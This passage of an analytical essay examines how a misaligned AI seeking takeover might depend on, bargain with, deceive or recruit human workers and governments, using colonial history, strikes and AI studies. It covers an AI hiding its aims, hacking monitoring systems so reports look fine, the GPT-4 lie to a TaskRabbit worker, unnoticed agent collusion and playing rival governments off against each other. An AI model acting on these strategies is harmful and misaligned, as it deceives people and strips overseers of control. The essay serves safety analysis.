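$$\text{years to catch up} = T \times \log_2 R$$

where $T$ is the number of years the smaller population takes to double and $R$ is how many times larger the other population is at the start.

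In New Zealand in 1840 there were 40 Māori for every settler, so the settler population had to double a little over five times to catch up. At the American colonies' growth rate, this would have taken about 120 years. But ships brought so many people that the number of settlers doubled about every four years at first. They caught up in about 18 years, partly because the Māori population fell.

Robots start much further behind than settlers did but could multiply faster. If factories made 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and doubled their output every year, and no robots wore out, they would outnumber today's eight billion people in 2043. That is 17 years, about as long as settlers in New Zealand took to outnumber the Māori. Factories may not be able to keep up such growth, though an AI might need far fewer robots than there are people.

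Copies could multiply faster still, but only until they filled the available chips. Their number might jump almost overnight and then grow at the pace of chip production. The native nations around the Great Lakes had decades to watch settlers approach, but people might get much less warning of such a jump.

Franklin described something close to copying when he compared a well-run nation to a polyp, a small water animal that regrows when cut in two. With enough room and food, he wrote, one nation could become ten, each as large and powerful as the first. He expected this growth to strengthen the British Empire. Twenty-five years later the colonies declared independence, and Franklin helped to draft the declaration. An AI's copies might also diverge, though they would start out more alike than the settlers and the people who stayed in Britain.

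### Why an AI could not yet live like settlers

Settlers could multiply without native help because they lived off the land. Each farm they took fed a family, whose children grew up and took more farms. Seizing land would not let an AI multiply in this way, because it needs chip factories, power stations and mines, which people still run.

Settlers also needed industry. Franklin noted that the growing colonies bought more and more British manufactures, and he expected their demand to soon exceed what Britain could supply. But the workers who made those goods were the settlers' own countrymen across the ocean, and native people could not persuade them to stop. An AI's chips, by contrast, come from factories staffed by the humans it would be trying to displace.

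Wolfe adds the qualification that settlers also benefited from a great deal of native work. They took over land that native people had cleared for fields or kept open as grassland with fire, and they grew maize and other crops that native farmers had developed. This work gave native people no leverage, because they could not withhold what they had already done. People have likewise already built the data centres that AI runs on and written most of the text it learned from, and in Shulman's scenario they would build its robot factories too.

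## What bargaining power people keep as AI needs fewer of them

People will still be able to withhold the work AI needs, but fewer and fewer of them will be doing it. AI probably needs tens of millions of people today. In the debate with Lee, Cotra said that whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 matters a great deal to anyone studying takeover. Once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or "willing defectors" could be enough to keep an AI running.

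### Ten million, ten thousand and one hundred workers

Suppose an AI needs some workers, has nobody to replace them, and would lose $1 trillion a year, after wages, if they all stopped work. The table shows how its position changes as it needs fewer workers.

| People needed | Most each could extract if all refused together | Cost of paying each an extra $50,000 a year | Share of humanity the AI must win over |
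|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | $100,000 | $500 billion | 1 in 800 |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $500 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 100 | $10 billion | $5 million | 1 in 80 million |

As the AI needs fewer workers, each one matters more, but the group also becomes much cheaper to buy off. Paying each worker an extra $50,000 would cost the AI $500 billion if it needed ten million people, which is half of what it stood to lose, but only $5 million if it needed a hundred.

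The last column concerns everyone else. If one person in a million would willingly work for a hostile AI, the world would contain about 8,000 such people. That is far more than a hundred, slightly fewer than 10,000 and far fewer than ten million. Some of them would lack the skills or live in the wrong place, but humanity as a whole could still lose its leverage long before AI could do without people entirely.

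A human ruler would struggle to watch ten million workers, but an AI might not. With Karnofsky's 300 million copies, it could assign one to each worker and have 97% left over. Forcing people to work would be much harder than watching them. If a million people stayed at home, the AI would need other people or robots to fetch them, or to do their jobs in the meantime. A group of only a hundred could agree on a plan in one room, but one informer could give them away, and a few guards could stop them from leaving.

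### What strikes show about small and large groups

*What Makes Unions Strong?* (Kim, 2014) describes a union's power in terms of its cohesion and the employer's dependence on it, meaning how fully the union controls the employer's supply of workers. If an AI needs fewer workers, they can stay united more easily, but the AI depends on them less if it can hire outsiders.

Workers' bargaining power also depends on their position in the economy. The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone used tables of what industries buy from one another to estimate how much a strike in each would damage the rest. According to New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy*, he found that workers in disruptive positions earned somewhat more but were hardly more likely to strike, perhaps because the threat of a strike was enough. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper for a 2026 conference, applies a similar method to occupations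 in the United States. Someone could use that method to find which jobs AI depends on most, which is close to the study Cotra wants.

A few people in critical jobs can have a lot of bargaining power if they are hard to replace. In January 2019, ten American air traffic controllers called in sick during a government shutdown, after more than a month without pay. They were highly trained for one job and hard to replace (CNN, 2019), so the authorities had to slow traffic in some of the country's busiest airspace. President Trump agreed to reopen the government the same day (Michigan Public, 2025). The absences were probably only part of the reason, since three airline chief executives had warned the day before that the shutdown was reaching a tipping point.

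In 1981, air traffic controllers had gone on strike in far greater numbers and lost. About a tenth of them soon went back to work, and the government fired the other 11,345, according to Democrat & Chronicle's *Flights to LaGuardia, other airports impacted by shortage of air traffic controllers*. It kept a reduced service going with supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff. The 1981 controllers were as skilled as those of 2019, but they demanded much more, and the government preferred a long disruption to agreeing. An AI could make the same choice if its hardware would last until it had trained replacement workers.

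### Chip workers and car workers in 2026

Some of the people AI depends on have already used their leverage. Workers at Samsung, a major supplier of memory chips for AI, saw staff at its rival SK Hynix receive record bonuses and wanted the same. One union's membership rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to over 76,000 the following April, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). So a large group can organise within months when it has a clear grievance and the employer is very profitable.

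Samsung's unions called off an 18-day strike after the company agreed to set aside 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit for special bonuses (Quartz, 2026). Sobhan (2026), in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, puts the bonus at about $370,000 for each of some 78,000 employees, or roughly $29 billion in all. Workers who made phones and televisions thought the deal favoured the chip staff, and a smaller union asked a court to block it. Within ten days of the vote, so many members had left the biggest union that it reportedly no longer represented a majority (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

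The Samsung workers won a share of the profits from AI. Hyundai's workers in South Korea also wanted a say over the machines that might replace them. Their union said "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement" (The Straits Times, *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea*, 2026). Strikes began in July and cost the company more than 1 trillion won ($723.5 million) in sales (Lee, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, Korea Times, 2026).

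Hyundai's workers got higher pay, large bonuses and a promise of 500 new technical jobs. On robots, the company agreed only to share information and discuss employment when it introduced new businesses. It still plans to deploy humanoid robots at its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and then more widely, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the vote, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026).

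An employer has good reason to grant workers bonuses more readily than a veto over automation. Suppose workers can extract 10 a year while the company needs them, and robots would cut this to 2. A veto over robots would cost the company 8 a year, or 80 over ten years, before counting the wages that robots would save, so the company would rather pay any single bonus below 80 than grant the veto. A misaligned AI would have an even stronger reason to offer its workers almost anything except control over automation, because its survival might depend on no longer needing them.

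### Scarce workers and replaceable ones

In *The Dictator's Handbook*, the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that a ruler is safest when he needs only a few supporters and can choose them from a large pool. He can afford to pay them well, and they stay loyal because he could easily replace them.

Suppose an AI needs 100 technicians and only 120 people in the world can do the work. Those people have a lot of leverage, because if 21 of them refuse, the AI will have too few. But if it needs 100 people to follow instructions through an earpiece, as in Cotra's suggested milestone, it can choose from billions, so the people it chooses have little leverage.

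Scarce workers can demand the most after an AI has spent money on something that is useless without their help. Economists call this problem hold-up. Suppose a chip factory costs 50 to build, is worth 80 when it works, and needs a particular team to get it running. Before building it, the AI would pay the team at most 30. Afterward, it would pay up to 80. If ten teams could each stop the factory, each might demand most of the 80, and they would have to agree on shares or all get nothing.

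An AI that foresaw this would train spare teams before it built anything. If it had a hundred jobs to cover, it could keep two spares for each, at $100,000 per person, for only $20 million a year. For ten million jobs, the same precaution would cost $2 trillion a year, twice the value of what it was trying to protect.

### Why an AI might act before it is independent

An AI could avoid rewarding people for help by waiting until machines did all of its work. James Miller argued in 2024 that competition might prevent it from waiting. He imagines several AI factions growing stronger relative to people, each hoping to take charge. The first to move could gain an advantage by seizing poorly defended data centres, but it would also start a war with humanity, perhaps before it was strong enough to win. A faction that could count on human allies might risk moving sooner. Miller suggests that Cortés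 was in a similar hurry because he wanted to conquer the Aztecs before another European did.

An AI that waits to act risks being discovered or replaced by a newer model, even if factions are not openly competing. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems might therefore disagree about when to act.

Waiting is therefore one of the AI's alternatives to human help, and the formula for leverage can include it:

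$$\text{most the ally can extract} = V \times \left(p_{\text{with}} - \max(p_{\text{without}},\; q \times p_{\text{later}})\right)$$

The new terms are $p_{\text{later}}$, the chance of winning alone after waiting, and $q$, the chance that nobody discovers, replaces or defeats the AI before then. If the result is negative, the ally cannot bargain for anything.

In the earlier example, victory is worth 100 and the chance of winning now is 60% with help and 10% without it. Suppose an AI in that position would have a 90% chance of winning later on its own.

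| Chance of surviving the wait | Value of waiting | Most the ally can extract |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 45 | 15 |
| 20% | 18 | 42 |

An AI that was nearly sure of surviving until it needed fewer people would turn down their help now, even if they asked for nothing in return, but one that expected its developer to retire it next month might offer a great deal for that help. If two AIs facing retirement wanted the same country's help, its government could play them off against each other, as Cortés did with the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans.

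Miller's argument assumes that the AI factions have different goals, that some expect to fall behind, and that none can suddenly leap far ahead of the rest. He mostly acknowledges these assumptions. If the strongest AI systems were all copies that shared a goal, they would have no rivals to hurry them, though they might still fear discovery.

### The difficulty of waiting quietly

An AI that chose to wait would have to behave well for years while people built the machines it needed. Shulman argues that training makes this hard because developers keep adjusting a model towards answers they rate highly. They could ask it to describe situations in which it would break the rules, or to propose experiments that would expose such behaviour, and reward it for useful evidence. He says human plotters have never had to keep a secret from opponents who could train them to reveal it.

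This protection works only as long as people control the computers that do the training and report the results. Shulman thinks an AI might hack those computers early on, and people would then keep receiving reports that all was well. Developers can miss coordination between agents even on their own hardware, as in the OpenAI incident.

Better testing and more frequent replacement of models would both make a misaligned AI less likely to survive if it waited. People could then demand more for their help, but the AI would also have more reason to attack early. An early attack would at least come from a weaker AI. Miller thinks people might defeat the first AI systems that tried to conquer them, just as the Mexica could have defeated Cortés if events had gone a little differently. He also warns that an AI unsure of winning might use terror to make people submit, whereas a much stronger one would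 not need to. The people with the most to offer an AI could therefore face the greatest danger from it.

### Supply chains as a point of control

Patel asked Shulman whether AI would be easy to stop because it relies on complicated global supply chains. Shulman thought this reliance would help only a little if the AI kept its aims secret, because the same supply chains would be building everything it needed to become independent. If the AI revealed itself early, it might spread to smaller groups of chips, but its large data centres would be exposed, so he expected it to begin in secret if it could.

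In his view, supply chains protect people mainly by giving governments a chance to regulate AI beforehand. The largest training runs might take place at a few companies in the United States and allied countries. Governments there could require a safety inspection before a company trains a model much larger than any previous one. Without such a rule, companies only months apart in AI development may each take risks because they expect a competitor to take them anyway.

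Cutting off new chips leaves the old ones running, so the timing of a cutoff matters. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If deliveries stopped today for two years, AI would end up with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had, but no fewer than it has now. That could give people time to examine a suspicious model, but it would do little to stop an AI that already had enough chips to win.

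A halt would also need support from governments that distrust one another, and Shulman expects fear of foreign rivals to be a common argument for weakening safety rules. Officials might set the wrong standard, since experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. But control over chip exports is probably the easiest form of leverage to use, because a government that has it can act without persuading millions of workers to strike.

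### When leverage is greatest

A single skilled worker's leverage probably peaks late, when an AI needs only a few people and has not yet found replacements for them. Humanity's collective leverage is greatest much earlier, while AI still needs millions of people in many countries and could not find enough willing helpers. By the stage Cotra calls supremacy in AI production, withholding labour would give people no leverage, because AI would produce more without them.

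People may not be able to tell when AI stops needing them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts a period in which people still do a few tasks but it isn't clear how hard they would be to replace. A misaligned AI could exploit this uncertainty. While it still needed people, it would benefit from convincing them that they were easy to replace, so that they asked for little. Once it could manage without them, it might benefit from making them feel indispensable, so that they did not become alarmed. Companies could get some evidence by sending the staff of a power station or chip factory home for a week and seeing what failed, although an AI that ran the machines could fake the result.

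To use their leverage at its peak, people would need a reason to stop helping an AI that seemed useful and well behaved. Strong evidence of misalignment would give them one, but it might come too late. Cotra suggests watching for AI systems trying to become more self-sufficient, which might give an earlier warning. Governments could also agree in advance which findings would halt new chips or robot factories, so they would not have to negotiate during a crisis. The agreement would need to include most of the countries that could supply an AI, or production would move elsewhere. Hyundai's union made its demand about two years before the first humanoids were due, while the company still needed its members, but it had no say over the factory in Georgia.

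## People who help an AI without knowing it

People can't use their leverage if they don't know they are helping. They would need to know that their work serves someone's wider plan, whose plan it is, and how badly that party needs the work.

Suppose an electrician earns $2,000 for a week spent connecting a backup power supply at a data centre. A misaligned AI secretly controls the site, and the new supply will raise its chance of a successful takeover from 40% to 45%. If the AI values success at $10 billion, the electrician's week is worth $500 million to it.

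An electrician who sees only a routine job will charge $2,000. If she notices that the client wants the work kept quiet, but assumes it is a company hiding something from its competitors, she might charge $4,000. If she knows that the client is an AI trying to take power, but thinks the backup supply is a minor convenience, she might believe that refusing would achieve nothing. She could demand close to $500 million only if she knew both what the AI was trying to do and how important the backup supply was. Most people would presumably rather stop a takeover than profit from one, so the main thing she loses by not knowing is the chance to refuse. If the AI could easily hire another electrician, she would have little bargaining power even if she knew all this, but she could still warn people.

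### People in ordinary jobs

Most unwitting helpers would probably be people doing their normal work. In Shulman's central case on the Dwarkesh Podcast, ordinary supply chains build everything an AI needs for independence. The AI has no reason to flee its developer's computers, because people who think they are curing diseases or competing with a rival country keep bringing it more chips. People may not have to build it an army, because an AI that runs the robot factories could decide what the factories make.

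Nobody would need to lie to the workers in this scenario. A technician who asked who had ordered the chips would get a true answer, because the customer would be a real company whose managers also didn't know they were helping an AI. The workers could still bargain over ordinary matters, as Samsung's did over bonuses, but they would have no reason to ask for anything that would hinder the AI. OpenAI was in a similar position during its agents' attack in July 2026.

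Shulman's case depends on the demanding assumption that AI systems have already defeated the security of the computers that monitor them, and that all the world's AI systems are in on the plan. One honest system, or one set of records beyond the AI's reach, might be enough to expose the plan.

### People hired by an AI they take for a person

An AI could also hire people directly and hide what it is. Shulman suggests it might steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, to pay people it hires online under false pretences. He doesn't think this would achieve much, since even tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a national army. Such workers would be more useful for a few jobs that the AI couldn't get done openly.

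The best-known example of an AI deceiving a hired worker comes from a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. ARC Evals, the group that ran the test and later became METR, published its record as *The TaskRabbit example*. The testers gave the model a false name and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and told it to get someone to open an account for it with another online service. A worker did this for $20. The model then ran into a picture puzzle designed to keep software out. Its first idea was to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't see pictures either, but a researcher replaced this idea with a hint to ask the worker.

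The worker solved one puzzle and then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the client was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, said it had a vision impairment, and received a second solution. This came too late to work, and the researchers stopped there.

This was weak evidence that GPT-4 could recruit people by itself, because the researchers chose the plan, operated the web browser and supplied the hint. But the model produced the lie without help. The worker asked the right question only after doing most of the job, and had no way to check the answer.

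People who know who their client is can still be misled if it lies about its aims. Patel gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who persuaded racist southern politicians over several decades that he was on their side. They knew who he was when they promoted him and helped to fund his career, but as president he did the opposite of what they wanted.

### Whether people can tell an AI from a person

Since 2023, models have become much better at passing for people in text. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges had five minutes, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without the character, the figure fell to 36%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More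 Human Than Real Humans*. The researchers later repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. Judges picked GPT-5, again playing a character, as the human 59% of the time (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

Bergen thought that models could seem human but might be less able to work out how to do so themselves. A Finnish experiment in May 2026 counts against this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions. They expected it to fail because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges often took casual, spoken-style Finnish as a sign of a human, and those who relied on language were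 wrong more often than right.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) also set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, but they got the opposite result. GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, fooled only one judge in 37 games. They suspect that other models passed because of short time limits. The Finnish result makes better models a likelier explanation, although its 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges did somewhat better than chance.

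These judges all knew that one of their partners was a machine, whereas someone taking on a job usually has no reason to wonder whether they are dealing with one. The closest experiment to that situation is by Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They put 786 people into small teams that worked together by text chat, without saying that some teammates were AI. Afterwards, the participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones, so they did no better than chance. People who knew more about AI were no more accurate. Software could tell the two apart very accurately using clues in the messages.

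In the group discussions described in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told AI participants from human ones with 72% accuracy. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that people could distinguish GPT-5's answers from human ones more often than chance, and that GPT-5 was better at it than they were. So people sometimes have a fair chance of spotting an AI in text if they are suspicious, but probably not otherwise.

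Voice and video have been harder to fake. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played recorded conversations to 397 people, who judged nine voice systems to be human only 7 to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, paid 200 people to make video calls without telling them that the other party was an AI. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. Some may have exaggerated, because the question revealed that they had been talking to an AI. Several of the systems in these two studies were already old when the results came out. The video agents also had an obvious weakness, an average delay of nearly four seconds before each reply, which developers can fix.

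### Websites where AI agents hire people

An AI agent no longer has to pretend to be human to find workers. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise tasks, choose workers and pay them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the site's 303 public listings on 20 February. Ninety-nine came through connections meant for software, though a person could have used those too. The site's records labelled the client as human in all 99 cases, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. Workers also saw only the task, not why the client wanted it done.

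The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, or about 45 for each of the roughly 12,000 places on offer. Clients had filled only about 300 of those places. The typical listing paid $25 per worker and drew 29 applications. Even a worker who knew that the client was an AI would have had almost no leverage, because so many others were waiting.

By the end of May, agents were still a small part of the market. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) counted 779 tasks, more than half of them cancelled by clients. The site labelled the client as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in only 71. Two rival sites had one listing between them, also from a supposed agent. These 72 agent listings appeared under just 20 names, and nobody had verified the labels. Three quarters of the tasks from supposed agents required someone to act in the physical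 world, compared with 45% of those from supposed humans. This fits the idea that AI mainly needs people for physical work, but 20 clients are too few to settle it.

According to its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the company's live projects include an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for AI and robotics companies. Some of its workers may therefore be helping robots learn jobs that people still do.

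### People who know and do not object

Many people seem willing to work for an AI. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people have signed up with RentAHuman, by the site's own count, or about one person in 10,000 worldwide. Some, including the article's author, were only curious, and running errands for an agent is very different from helping one take power. But an AI that needed a few thousand knowing helpers might start by looking among people like these.

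Others become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT the following February despite further protests. These users wanted to keep a product they liked, and nothing suggests that they would have helped it against other people. Still, they organised quickly to stop a developer from replacing a model, which a misaligned AI might also want to prevent.

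An AI could also appeal to people's sense of fairness. Shulman imagines AI systems asking why they should obey officials they had no part in electing. He thinks people should come to give AI systems moral consideration, so such an appeal could persuade thoughtful people as well as gullible ones. Governments might also help an AI knowingly, to gain an advantage over their rivals.

Willing helpers would have more leverage than deceived ones, because they could set terms and threaten to leave. But people who help out of affection or conviction may never make that threat.

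### What Tlaxcala knew about the Spaniards

Cortés's allies knew more than most of these helpers would. Tlaxcala's leaders knew they were helping Spaniards defeat the Mexica, and after the retreat of 1520 they could see how much the surviving Spaniards needed them. They could count the Spaniards in front of them but could not know how many more would follow from a kingdom of millions across the ocean.

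Not knowing this may have affected what the Tlaxcalans asked for. In Muñoz Camargo's account, they bargained in 1520 for a share of the conquests. Limits on Spanish settlement would have helped their descendants more, but by the time the Tlaxcalans feared the settlers, they could only petition for them. The Māori chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi likewise could not foresee how soon settlers would outnumber their people.

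People who deal with an AI can't tell how many copies of it are running, because the same messages could come from a single copy or from one of a million. To judge what the AI might become, a helper would need to know how many chips it could use, now and later, and few people outside the largest companies could find that out.

### What disclosure could restore

Rules requiring AIs to identify themselves would help people who deal with honest companies. But a misaligned AI could lie, as GPT-4 did, so hiring sites would have to check their clients. At present, most checks are on workers. YeckehZaare found that 31% of the tasks required workers to prove their identity, while the labels on clients remained unverified. A live video call might expose some AI clients for now. None of these checks would catch an AI if a person willingly acted as the client on its behalf.

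Identity checks would do little for people in ordinary jobs, since their employers really are human. These workers would need evidence about the AI's aims, which might come from a whistleblower at an AI company. But the company's staff can report only what they notice, and an AI that controlled the monitoring systems could hide a great deal from them. Workers would also need to know how much the AI depended on them. They could learn this from the count of essential jobs that Cotra wants, but an AI could use the same count to see which jobs to automate first.

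All of this has to happen while people still have work to withhold. If the chance of discovering the AI's aims is $d$ each year, and it will need human workers for another $n$ years, then

$$\text{chance of finding out in time} = 1 - (1 - d)^n$$

| Chance of discovery each year | AI needs people for 5 more years | AI needs people for 2 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 19% |
| 30% | 83% | 51% |

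These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that faster automation can cancel out much of the benefit of better detection. They are also optimistic, because they treat a discovery on the last day as in time. An electrician who learns the truth after connecting the backup supply can only refuse to maintain it, and by then a robot may be doing the maintenance.

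## Factions that expect to use AI against their rivals

Some people might knowingly help an AI because they feared a human rival more. Tlaxcala's leaders faced a similar choice when Cortés arrived in 1519, and they disagreed about it.

### The council's debate in 1519

Tlaxcala had recently lost a war. By Ocon's account, the neighbouring city of Cholula broke away from it in 1517 with Mexica help. The Mexica then besieged Tlaxcala for months, starved many of its people and made it pay tribute. Ocon's source for the siege is a historian whose methods he calls questionable. But Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, also says that Cholula changed sides a year or two before the Spaniards came.

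Cortés sent four Cempoalan envoys to Tlaxcala with a sword, a crossbow, a silk hat and a letter that nobody there could read. They said he wanted an alliance against the Mexica. But Cempoala still paid tribute to the Mexica, so the Tlaxcalans thought the envoys might be spies and discussed killing them.

The fullest account of what followed comes from Francisco Cervantes de Salazar, a Spanish scholar who wrote around 1560 and drew on native leaders who had survived the conquest. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Lapham's Quarterly, 2020) retells it. Maxixcatzin urged the council to join Cortés and rise against the Mexica. Xicotencatl the Elder replied that nothing is harder to resist than an "enemy within", and asked why people who had never accepted a king should shed their blood only to become slaves.

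The council was divided until another leader proposed a compromise. Tlaxcala would invite Cortés in, and the old man's son, Xicotencatl the Younger, would ambush him with warriors from the Otomí, a people who lived along its borders. If the ambush failed, Tlaxcala would blame the Otomí and make the alliance after all.

Most historians think Cervantes de Salazar invented the speeches. Lapham's Quarterly defends them by pointing out that the same council left records of skilled debate later in the century. Those records make a real debate more likely, but they don't confirm what anyone said in 1519. By 1560 people knew how the alliance had turned out, so the warning about slavery may partly reflect hindsight.

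The ambush did not stop the Spaniards, and the war that followed hurt both sides. Beatty (2017) writes in *Tcquinchpanolli ica Tlaxcala* that Cortés burned five or six villages of about a hundred houses each. He also cut the hands off about 50 Tlaxcalans who had brought food to his camp, because he believed they were spies. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans were winning, but with such heavy losses that the council chose peace. The younger Xicotencatl ignored four orders to stop fighting. He gave in only when the troops from Maxixcatzin's province and from Huexotzinco, an allied city, went home.

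Hassig sees a struggle for power behind this quarrel. Two of Tlaxcala's four provinces dominated the others. Maxixcatzin's province had the main market, and the Xicotencatls' controlled the army. A victory over the Spaniards would have strengthened the general, while an alliance strengthened Maxixcatzin.

Cortés went next to Cholula, where he massacred the nobles. Hassig suspects that the Tlaxcalans steered him there, since the city was not on his route to Tenochtitlan. The attack tested whether he would fight the Mexica's friends, and it helped Maxixcatzin, whose family had ties to the losing side in Cholula. This is an inference, but it explains the detour better than the Spanish story of a hidden Mexica army, which the Mexica had hardly had time to send.

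### The hanging of Xicotencatl the Younger

Maxixcatzin died of smallpox in 1520, and his heir was only 12 or 13. For about four months the younger Xicotencatl had no serious rival in Tlaxcala, yet there is no record that he acted against the Spaniards. In the spring of 1521 he led an army to join them at Texcoco.

Bernal Díaz says in his memoir (available in translation from Project Gutenberg) that Xicotencatl slipped away that night to seize the lands of a rival commander, Chichimecateuctli. Cortés sent messengers after him with generous promises. Xicotencatl replied that the Spaniards would not have lasted so long if his father and Maxixcatzin had taken his advice. When an officer begged him to spare Xicotencatl, Cortés said he would think about it, but then had him hanged.

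Hassig doubts this story. A general who wanted to take over Tlaxcala would hardly have marched his army for three days and then gone home without it. Many other allies left after a defeat that June, and nobody punished them. Cortés did not mention the execution in his letters. Chichimecateuctli, who reported the desertion, gained the most from it. Hassig suggests in this article that Cortés's men either seized Xicotencatl in Texcoco that night or caught him after he learned of a plot against him and fled. Either way, he thinks the real reasons for the hanging were politics and rivalry.

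In either version, Cortés could by then risk killing Tlaxcala's leading general. He had a second major ally in Texcoco, his warships were ready, and most of Tlaxcala's soldiers were camped around him. He could hardly have hanged the general in July 1520, when he needed Tlaxcala's food and shelter to survive. People who opposed their own country's alliance with an AI would likewise be safest while the AI still needed that country.

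### Whether Tlaxcala made a mistake

Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed Cortés's force in 1519, but it would have borne the losses alone and still been surrounded by the Mexica. If it had let him pass, he might have made a deal with Moctezuma, whose envoys were already trying to win him over. An alliance with Cortés offered a way out of a war with the Mexica that Hassig thinks Tlaxcala was bound to lose eventually.

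The council had some warning of how the Spaniards treated people. It knew about the burned villages, and the Cempoalans could have told it that Cortés had destroyed the statues of their gods. It could not have known how many Spaniards would follow or that smallpox was coming. Given what its leaders knew, joining was reasonable. A fairer criticism is that they did not get firm terms in 1519, when Cortés was short of food and men.

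The peoples of Mexico might have done better if they had all refused to help Cortés, though other Spaniards would surely have come. Hassig points out that nobody at the time was defending the interests of "Indians" against Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans, the Mexica and the people of Texcoco each had their own interests. Similarly, governments that received an offer from an AI might not think of themselves as defending humanity.

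### Why each rival might accept

Suppose an AI offers help to two rival governments. If both refuse, each keeps what it has, worth 10. If only one accepts, it conquers the other, which is left with nothing. The winner ends up with 20 if the AI keeps its word and nothing if it doesn't. If both accept, they fight a ruinous war, and each ends up with 5 if the AI keeps its word and nothing otherwise. The table shows what one government can expect.

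| Its choice | If its rival refuses | If its rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 0 |
| Accept, if the AI has a 60% chance of keeping its word | 12 | 3 |
| Accept, if the AI has a 30% chance of keeping its word | 6 | 1.5 |

At 60%, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept and get 3 each. If both had refused, each would have had 10.

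At 30%, a government that is sure its rival will refuse does better by refusing too. But it should accept if it thinks its rival is more than about 73% likely to accept. Distrust of the AI is therefore not enough to protect the two governments, because each also has to believe that the other is likely enough to refuse.

Refusing the offer is harder with more rivals. If there are ten governments, and each of the other nine has an independent 14% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is about 74%. If a single rival with AI is as dangerous as in the table, that is enough to make a government accept an offer it thinks is probably a trick.

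The government that accepts first is also likely to trust the AI too much. Suppose the true chance that the AI will keep its word is 30%, but the ten governments' estimates range from 10% to 55%. Even if each expects the others to refuse, the one with the 55% estimate will accept, because it expects to gain 11 by accepting and only 10 by refusing.

Tlaxcala's decision in 1520 followed this pattern. When Cuitláhuac, the new Mexica ruler, proposed that the region's peoples unite against the Spaniards, Xicotencatl the Younger agreed. Maxixcatzin, who did not trust the Mexica, called him a coward and a traitor and pushed him down some steps, according to Vázquez Morales. Some of the Mexica's own subjects also ignored Cuitláhuac's call because they saw a chance to escape his rule.

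An AI could make refusal harder by convincing each government that the others had already agreed. In his AXRP interview, Davidson says coup leaders do this by calling the senior commanders together and announcing that everyone present supports the coup. Some commanders may be opposed, but nobody objects, and each takes the others' silence as agreement. Governments could check with one another before answering an AI, but rivals might not believe each other.

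### Pressure to use AI that people do not fully trust

Most governments and companies will build or buy AI as a tool, and competition may push them to rely on systems they have doubts about. Forethought expects armies to be cautious at first. But if millions of AI researchers were designing weapons, military technology might advance so quickly that an army that waited would be unable to defend itself against its rivals. If officials warned that the new systems could seize power, their colleagues could easily dismiss the danger as speculative because it had never happened before. During a war, leaders might consider a badly tested system less dangerous than defeat.

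Forethought imagines a similar dispute inside an AI company. Some engineers want a new system to refuse unethical orders as well as illegal ones, but managers persuade the company that this would harm productivity. As in Tlaxcala, the people who argue for relying on a powerful newcomer may be the ones who would gain most from it.

In *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, a 2026 World Economic Forum talk at Davos, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described how smaller countries could come under pressure. If Americans used AI to invent financial products that no human fully understands, another country could admit the products to its markets without knowing how to regulate them, or keep them out and cut itself off from the American financial system.

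There is less direct evidence for these predictions. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the company did not notice that its own agents were working together. This supports part of the argument by showing that companies rely on AI they can't fully monitor, but it does not show that OpenAI did so because it feared its competitors.

### Plotters whose AI takes power from them

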